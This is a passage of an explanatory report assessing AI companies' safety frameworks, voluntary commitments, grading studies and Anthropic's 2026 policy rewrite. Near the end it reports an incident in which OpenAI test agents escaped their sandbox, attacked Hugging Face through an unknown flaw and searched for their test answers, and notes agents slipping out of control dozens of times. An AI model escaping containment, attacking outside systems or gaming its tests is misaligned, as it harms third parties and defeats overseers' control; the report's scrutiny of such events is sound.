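Suppose theft is the only way the model could cause this damage, and thieves who obtained it would have a 20% chance of causing it within the year. Under such a rule, the developer must keep the yearly chance of theft below 5% (0.01 ÷ 0.20). If the next model gave thieves a 50% chance, the limit would fall to 2%. Security level 3 is good enough only if it keeps the chance of theft below these limits.

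Nobody can do this calculation for OpenAI's High threshold in biology, because OpenAI says how much harm it counts as severe, but not what yearly chance of that harm it would accept or how likely the harm would be without safeguards. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the safeguards and still disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough.

Other companies leave a similar gap. The table sets some of their definitions beside the aviation limit.

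| Who set it | Stated harm | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | Less than one per billion flight hours |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | For example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
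| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" risk |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no definition | None |

No company in SaferAI's study expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none scored above 10% on that criterion.

### How much depends on the grader

Two graders assessed Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks in December 2025 and ranked the companies in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+.

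Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to other graders also counting things like published research and system cards. This makes sense for the index's overall grades but doesn't really explain the framework grades, because the reviewers worked from SaferAI's own four indicators. Most of the difference presumably comes from the reviewers' judgement and the weights they chose.

Meta's lead in the SaferAI study also depends on how the areas are weighted. Meta is ahead in three areas, but Google DeepMind is seven points ahead in risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three areas for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by about one point.

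A framework's score can also change without any revision to the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet from July that follows SaferAI's scheme, gives OpenAI 27% for risk identification. SaferAI's later study gives it 32%, although OpenAI had not revised its framework in the meantime. A five-point gap between two companies is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the gap between Anthropic and Cohere is far too large to explain this way.

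It is harder to tell whether the scores reward detail over substance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold that is much too high. Risk tolerances have the same problem. Campos and colleagues give, as an example of an acceptable format, a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is precise, but over ten years it would allow about a 65% chance of at least one such event (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

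xAI scored 16% for governance, ahead of Google DeepMind's 12%, even though xAI got only 10% for its rules on releasing models and Google DeepMind got at least 50%. xAI made up the difference partly on culture. It received 50% for the tone set by its leaders, based on statements that are easy to make, such as "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models".

The index may have the same weakness. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- after it dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary, although one reviewer thought that dropping it had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. Reviewers praised the new version's detailed definitions and outside reviews, and may have judged that these outweighed the loss. The panel also had a new member, which may have affected the grade. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders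 can't tell which explanation is right.

Some of the detail in the grading matters because close reading reveals weakened promises that few readers would notice without comparing versions line by line. Google DeepMind lost marks for removing the example of a doubling from its threshold for faster AI research, leaving only the words "substantially accelerating". xAI lost marks for changing "would" to "may" in several places.

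### The graders' own commitments

Campos, Papadatos and Murray worked on both the standard and the study that applies it. They believe that frameworks should let outsiders hold companies to account, so flexible wording loses marks. Someone who saw frameworks mainly as a way for companies to learn might prefer flexible wording, at least while the science is at an early stage. Stelling and colleagues recognise this and say that their results don't settle which purpose frameworks should serve.

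The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. A company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria, so G42's high marks don't show that the grading was biased, but they aren't independent evidence that the advice works either. The index doesn't cover G42, so there is no second grade to compare with SaferAI's.

The Future of Life Institute also takes positions on AI safety. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that companies pursuing superintelligence lack a plan for managing it safely. The index's information-sharing indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. These indicators affect the overall grade but not the grade for frameworks.

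The overlap between graders is perhaps a bigger problem than any one group's opinions. When SaferAI and the index both report a lack of numerical thresholds, they are partly applying the same criteria to the same evidence. Murray also led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report's second edition, in which Bengio and colleagues make a similar criticism. It is easy to confirm that the thresholds are missing by reading the frameworks. Whether that is a serious fault is a matter of judgement, and the three documents don't provide three independent opinions on it because they share contributors.

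### Whether the risks can be measured well enough

The main objection to this standard is that nobody can estimate the risks of AI well enough to set numerical limits. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how often parts fail, but the worst AI disasters have never happened, so there is no record of how often they occur. Attackers also adapt to safeguards. A made-up probability could be worse than none if it gave a company false confidence, especially since the people making the estimate may also want to release the model.

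Some companies take this view of particular risks in their frameworks. Google DeepMind sets no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk it would accept, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers research on their likelihood too immature. Stelling and colleagues also cite a commercial objection from the Frontier Model Forum, which warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

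Campos and colleagues, who favour the standard, concede in a footnote that quantifying the link between capabilities and risks remains difficult and will need better methods. In the meantime, they suggest asking experts. For instance, a panel could estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the unsolved problems that frontier AI poses at each stage of risk management.

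Anterola and colleagues' attempt to estimate cyber risk suggests that such estimates need to become much more precise. A company with estimates as rough as theirs couldn't honestly claim to know that its yearly risk was below 1% rather than, say, 5%. The 60% threshold in the fictional Cybench rule is also already out of date.

But the objection applies to only some of the criteria. Without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, a company can still appoint a risk officer, hire an auditor, or promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past its filters will succeed in a standard test. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets of this kind.

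Even if the objection holds and every company is excused from putting a number on the risk it accepts, a rough calculation suggests that most of the low marks would remain. Risk analysis is the area that depends most on estimating probabilities. If it is left out and the other three areas count equally, the median company's total rises only from 18% to about 19%, and Anthropic's from 34% to about 39%.

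## Records of whether companies kept their safety promises

AI companies seem to keep their voluntary safety promises unevenly, but the evidence is thin and mostly shows what they have disclosed. The main study scores promises from 2023, before most of the frameworks existed. Anyone can check which signatories of the Seoul commitments have published a framework, and eight of the 20 had not by the end of 2025. Critics have accused a few companies of breaking their own rules, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on these accusations as of December 2026.

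### The White House commitments

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on whether their public documents showed that they had kept their commitments. Bengio and colleagues rely on this study in the second key update and the second edition.

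The commitments cover red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They also cover content provenance, which means marking AI-generated audio and images so people can identify them. The remaining three concern public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

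The White House text did not specify what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators that use its wording. For model weights, they looked for evidence that a company stored the weights securely, had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and gave access only to people who needed it for their jobs. A company earned a point for each indicator if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met that indicator. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count.

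Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed 75.6% of the time, which Wang and colleagues call substantial, though two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

| Company | Overall score | Content provenance | Model weight security | Framework by end of 2025 |
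|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 100% | 67% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | 100% | 0% | No |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Salesforce | 50% | 100% | 0% | No |
| Cohere | 43% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% | 100% | 0% or 100% | No |
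| Scale AI | 37% or 40% | 100% | 0% | No |
| Adobe | 37% | 100% | 0% | No |
| Inflection | 37% | 100% | 0% | No |
| Stability AI | 37% | 75% | 0% | No |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | 0% | No |

The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, and no company met them all. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments fit its business practices better.

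Palantir and Scale AI each have two figures because the study is inconsistent. Its text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points for model weights, but its grid of scores gives Palantir all three points. This discrepancy also explains why the average for model weights is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The lower average is probably right, because according to the text no company got full marks and only Anthropic reported a programme against insider threats.

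### Low scores and broken promises

Companies scored highest on content provenance, at 92%, and lowest on model weights. The second key update repeats this ranking, but both results are somewhat misleading.

Half of the companies don't make models that produce audio or images, so they had no such content to mark, but they received full points for provenance anyway. The eight that do make such models averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The automatic points account for 32 of the 256 in the grid. Leaving out the provenance indicators for the companies they don't apply to would lower the overall score from 53% to 50%.

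A score of zero for model weight security means the researchers found no adequate public statement. Companies have good reason to say little about their security, and they never promised the White House to publish the details. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Still, each of the three indicators was met by at least one company without apparent harm, so the others could presumably say more than they do.

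Public reporting is the one commitment for which silence counts against a company, because the promise was to publish. The average score was 64%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell those models, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit in the study's grid for reporting safety evaluations. This is the study's best evidence of broken promises, but it is not conclusive. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best at the time (the industry's best for the July signatories, the company's own best for the September ones), and companies could withhold test results that would be irresponsible to publish.

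The scoring can also be too generous, because it relies on the companies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct pointed the opposite way. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers did not accept every claim, however. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication.

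Even a perfect score would not show that a commitment had changed a company's behavior, which is one reason Wang and colleagues want signatories to report what they did differently as a result.

### What carries over to the frameworks

Bengio and colleagues infer from this study that adherence will probably vary, which seems fair as long as they mean adherence that outsiders can see. The study's percentages carry over much less well.

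The study scored eight of the twelve companies with frameworks. They averaged 67.5%, above the study's overall average, while its other eight companies averaged less than 40%. G42, Magic, Naver and xAI also have frameworks, but the study has no scores for them.

About seven of the frameworks came out after the study's cutoff, so its scores don't reflect them. Amazon earned only one of the three points for model weights, but its 2025 framework devotes nearly three pages to the subject. A company's score can therefore rise a lot when it writes down what it does, even if its practices haven't changed.

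The result on red-teaming, an average of 35%, is probably more relevant because every if-then commitment depends on testing for dangerous abilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the kinds of risk named in the commitment, which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The others may have done more testing than they described, but outsiders had no way to know.

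The White House commitments differ from frameworks most in how much companies must give up to keep them. None of the study's 30 indicators covers a promise to delay or cancel a model, which the strictest parts of a framework require. Marking images or opening a bug bounty is easy compared with holding back a product while rivals release theirs. A company that reliably kept all its White House commitments might still break its framework when following it would hurt its business, so the study may well overestimate how reliably companies will keep the promises that matter most.

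Outsiders trying to score how well companies follow their frameworks would also have to deal with the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticise, the same obstacle that Wang and colleagues faced.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is much easier to check than most, because it had a deadline and a visible result. Seven companies published their first framework in 2025, most of them in early February, shortly before the Paris summit. xAI met the deadline with only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

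METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, shows where all 20 signatories stood in December 2025:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Published something related | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
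| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) count eight signatories that failed to keep the commitment, including all three Chinese ones, in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They relied on METR's list and evidently counted IBM and Samsung as failures. That seems right for IBM, whose summary is not a plan for managing severe risks. Samsung's case is less clear, because models small enough to run on a phone may not be frontier AI.

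Most of the signatories that did not publish a framework are outside the United States. Nine of the 11 American signatories published one, compared with only three of the other nine. Some of the other six may have had no frontier models, but they could have said so in a short public statement.

The count of twelve may also overstate how fully the companies that published frameworks kept their promise. The law firm Freshfields notes that each signatory agreed to release details of its risk thresholds before the summit in France. Three of the twelve frameworks have no capability thresholds. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so this doesn't prove a breach, but nine of 20 is arguably a better count of companies that published a clear trigger for action.

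There is little sign that the companies without frameworks published them in 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none when the Future of Life Institute published its index in July. For 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, the latest firm evidence is METR's December 2025 list. Mistral came last in the index overall, but xAI also received a failing grade, even though it has a framework.

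### The separate Chinese pledges

Chinese developers have made safety promises despite the lack of frameworks from Chinese signatories. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, they pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them throughout their life, and set up ways to manage security flaws.

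A July 2025 update added a promise to do more to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed in December signed the update. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote from the two pledges contain no thresholds and no promise to stop if a model proves too dangerous. In that respect, the pledges are closer to the White House commitments than to the frameworks.

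Evidence that Chinese developers have kept their safety promises is also scarce. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. If so, it would still score zero in a study like Wang and colleagues', despite having done some of the work.

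### Accusations that companies broke their own rules

Complaints in 2025 often concerned late paperwork. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it had tested the model thoroughly and was keeping its commitments. It is unclear whether the delay was a breach, because the Seoul text requires companies to be transparent but sets no deadline for this after a release.

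In 2026, similar complaints gained legal weight because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The first prominent case concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In February, it became the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

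OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests had shown no long-range autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

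Much of this dispute is about what the framework means. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI interpreted its own rule when the stricter reading would have required more safeguards, and it could have clarified the text earlier. The dispute is also about whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. For other thresholds, OpenAI has added safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had crossed them, but here it seems to have accepted weaker evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold.

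The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, described in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier in several categories. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gives a tier in any category. The Midas Project counts this as at least three violations.

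OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and that the newer document explains how its practices under the Preparedness Framework meet legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the two documents define their upper levels in almost the same words. A reader can infer that Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, belongs in the top cyber tier.

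The answer does not work for loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI may have assigned a tier privately, and whether that was a breach depends on whether it had promised to publish the result. If it assigned no tier, the case for a breach is strong. The public also had more reason to want this missing assessment that summer than any other.

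In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside world. They then looked for the answers to their test, having inferred that Hugging Face might be storing them. OpenAI said the incident showed a need for stronger protections and closer monitoring during testing.

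On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has answered subpoenas mostly with public or heavily redacted material.

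This is the most serious of the accusations, but it may not settle whether OpenAI broke its framework. The state is suing under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and "internal policies" could include rules that OpenAI never published. A court could find that the testing endangered the public without deciding what the framework required. The allegations are only one side's account so far. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission but agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

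State officials seem to know little more about other companies. At a hearing on the attack in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

None of these records covers promises that a company withdraws before it has to keep them. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. The Seoul commitments allow such changes if the company explains them.

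## Cases in which a framework was applied or rewritten

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. These are the best public examples of companies applying their frameworks, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its general promise to stop training or releasing a model it could not make safe enough. The framework allowed Anthropic to do this, so someone checking whether the company follows its current text would find no violation.

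### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had defined by then. A model met the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use CBRN weapons, compared with the tools available in 2023.

In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. One group could use only the internet, while another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, about 2.5 times as high, but every participant made critical errors.

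| Test | Anthropic's reference levels | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less: acceptable risk. 5 times or more: significant additional risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50%: under the threshold. Above 80%: over it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
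| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous model |

These results were mixed. The planning trial result was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the score on one virology task was above the level that would indicate a dangerous model. On the 33 questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, along with mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

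Anthropic judged the trial result too close to its limit to rule out that the threshold had been reached, which seems right given the size of the groups. Each average has a margin of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). That range is too wide to distinguish acceptable risk from significant risk. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of 1.82 for Opus 4, which has a different warning level and evidently comes from another trial.

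Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the decision to add ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. The company had not determined that the model needed them, and it might remove them if it later found that the model was below the threshold. But its framework, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), already required it to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below. The protections were therefore required as well as precautionary. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, raised scores by a factor of 1.7 and kept the older safeguards.

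The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' inputs and Claude's outputs in real time and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report such methods and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Vetted users can get exemptions for legitimate work.

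To protect the model weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access must give a reason and get a second person's approval. The company also introduced what it called preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a slow enough connection would give staff time to notice a theft.

### ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

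OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The relevant threshold, High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, concerns help for novices. According to the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold. But earlier models were already close, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over it.

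The test results were again mixed. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent scored higher than earlier OpenAI models but lower than the median expert, who scored 42%. On a set of virology problems, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found a clearer improvement on tasks that require combining many sources. It chose ten very hard biology questions that depend on a thorough literature search. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. During two other tests, however, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds, without its usual long series of searches, and it scored lower than o3. Those scores are weak evidence of what the model could do when working normally.

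Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that rarely refused requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI's threshold is about novices, so these findings were a reason for concern but fairly weak evidence that the model had crossed it.

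OpenAI treated the model as High anyway and activated the safeguards its framework requires at that level. It later did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, and the system card, *GPT-5*, gives the reason in almost the same words. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, points out that ChatGPT agent was the first system for which OpenAI relied on its safeguards to argue for safety. OpenAI could previously argue that its models lacked the dangerous ability, so a successful jailbreak mattered less then.

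The International AI Safety Report gives less detail about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's model card and report that the company's tests before release could not rule out misuse for biological weapons. They write that all three developers used stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. They do not compare the companies' thresholds or test scores, so their account does not show whether the three had similar evidence for their similar decisions.

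### What outsiders could confirm

| Subject | What outsiders could confirm | What rested on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Anthropic and OpenAI named outside groups that took part in testing | Most scores, and the results that Anthropic withheld as sensitive |
| Safeguards against misuse | The companies announced them, and people in Anthropic's bounty programme could attack the classifiers | How often attacks succeed in normal use, and how much misuse monitoring catches |
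| Security of the weights | Anthropic held certificates for general security standards | Whether the new controls work, and what the auditors of their design found |

Even the outside testing is only partly independent evidence, because the public reads about it in the companies' system cards. Anthropic does publish awkward findings. Its bounty programme and other tests found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which it says it fixed. It also reports that audits of its planned ASL-3 controls led to "important suggestions", without saying what they were. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unfixed weaknesses, but outsiders then cannot judge how serious the problems were.

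One requirement was specific enough to check against a reported figure. Version 2.2 predicted that ASL-3 security would need roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, just inside the range. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic decides which jobs count as related to security.

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's caution and its use of outside testers but left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse. This seems the right assessment of all three cases. They are reasonably good evidence that companies will add safeguards when results are uncertain, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. They also don't show what a company would do if its framework required it to withhold a valuable model, because all three companies could add safeguards and still release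 theirs.

The cases offer some evidence that a framework can change a company's behaviour. In explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic might otherwise have delayed them.

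### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's new framework took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had described the previous one, version 2.2, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [the industry recommendations] unilaterally".

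| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay development and deployment only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Uncertain test results | Act as though the model has crossed the threshold | Discuss the evidence and the remaining risk in a published report |
| Help for expert teams making biological weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected but not yet defined | At least ASL-3 protections, applied to more kinds of use |
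| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | At minimum, security against theft by states | Security research projects, close monitoring of internal AI development, and externally reviewed reports |
| Regular reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports with each deployment | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic promises to delay in two scenarios. In the first, it has or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

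These promises do not cover the case in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The promises also apply only to highly capable models, which for now means those that could double the rate of AI progress. A model dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would trigger neither promise, although Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

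Uncertainty also has a different effect under the new text. In 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards because of doubt about Opus 4. Under version 3.0, it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether a scenario applies, so uncertainty now tends to leave it free to continue.

Some other changes make the framework stricter. Risk Reports must give an overall assessment of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the framework can no longer approve a report on their own if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to oversee the company's mission, must also approve it.

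Version 3.0 also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are explicitly not firm commitments. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them. One was to launch research projects on much stronger security, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for those projects. Publishing such goals puts some pressure on the company, but launching a project is easier than making the model weights secure.

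### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says it rewrote its framework mainly because the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the highest safety standards alone.

Anthropic gives biology as an example of ambiguity. By 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but those results were also unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, but the unclear results weakened its case.

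This is a good argument against expecting thresholds to create agreement, but a less convincing reason to drop a promise to pause. Version 2.2 already had a rule for unclear results, and Anthropic had followed it with Opus 4 at what it calls a reasonable cost.

Anthropic supports its claim that the higher standards are difficult to meet by citing RAND, an American research organisation, which has concluded that its top security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". But version 3.0 names a RAND level for only two of its four thresholds, and both are roughly SL4, one level lower. RAND's finding therefore shows how hard the problem eventually becomes, but not that the standard Anthropic now recommends cannot be met.

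The most important reason is competition. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then be more dangerous than if Anthropic had kept going. Whether this is right depends partly on how close the competitors are and whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes them more careful, both of which are hard to measure.

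If every company accepts this argument, it's possible that none will have to delay, even if all would prefer a joint pause. For example, if three equally advanced companies lack adequate safeguards and each promises to delay only if the others are safe, all three can continue. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and argues that outside bodies should ultimately judge all frontier developers' safety arguments. Until such a body exists, conditional promises do little to prevent companies from racing each other.

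Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the framework's purpose. Readers can at least see what Anthropic gave up, which would have been much harder if the company had weakened the definitions.

### Reactions to the rewrite

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, was cautiously favourable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

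Harsher criticism came on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The statement judges the whole company, so someone could agree with the criticism of version 3.0 without accepting that judgement.

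Anthropic's old promise already had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The rewrite moved this exception from a footnote into the basic design of the framework. This is still a substantial change, because pausing used to be the rule and now applies only in particular circumstances.

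In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company can do that without a framework, so the clarification does not restore the commitment.

### Frameworks that companies can revise

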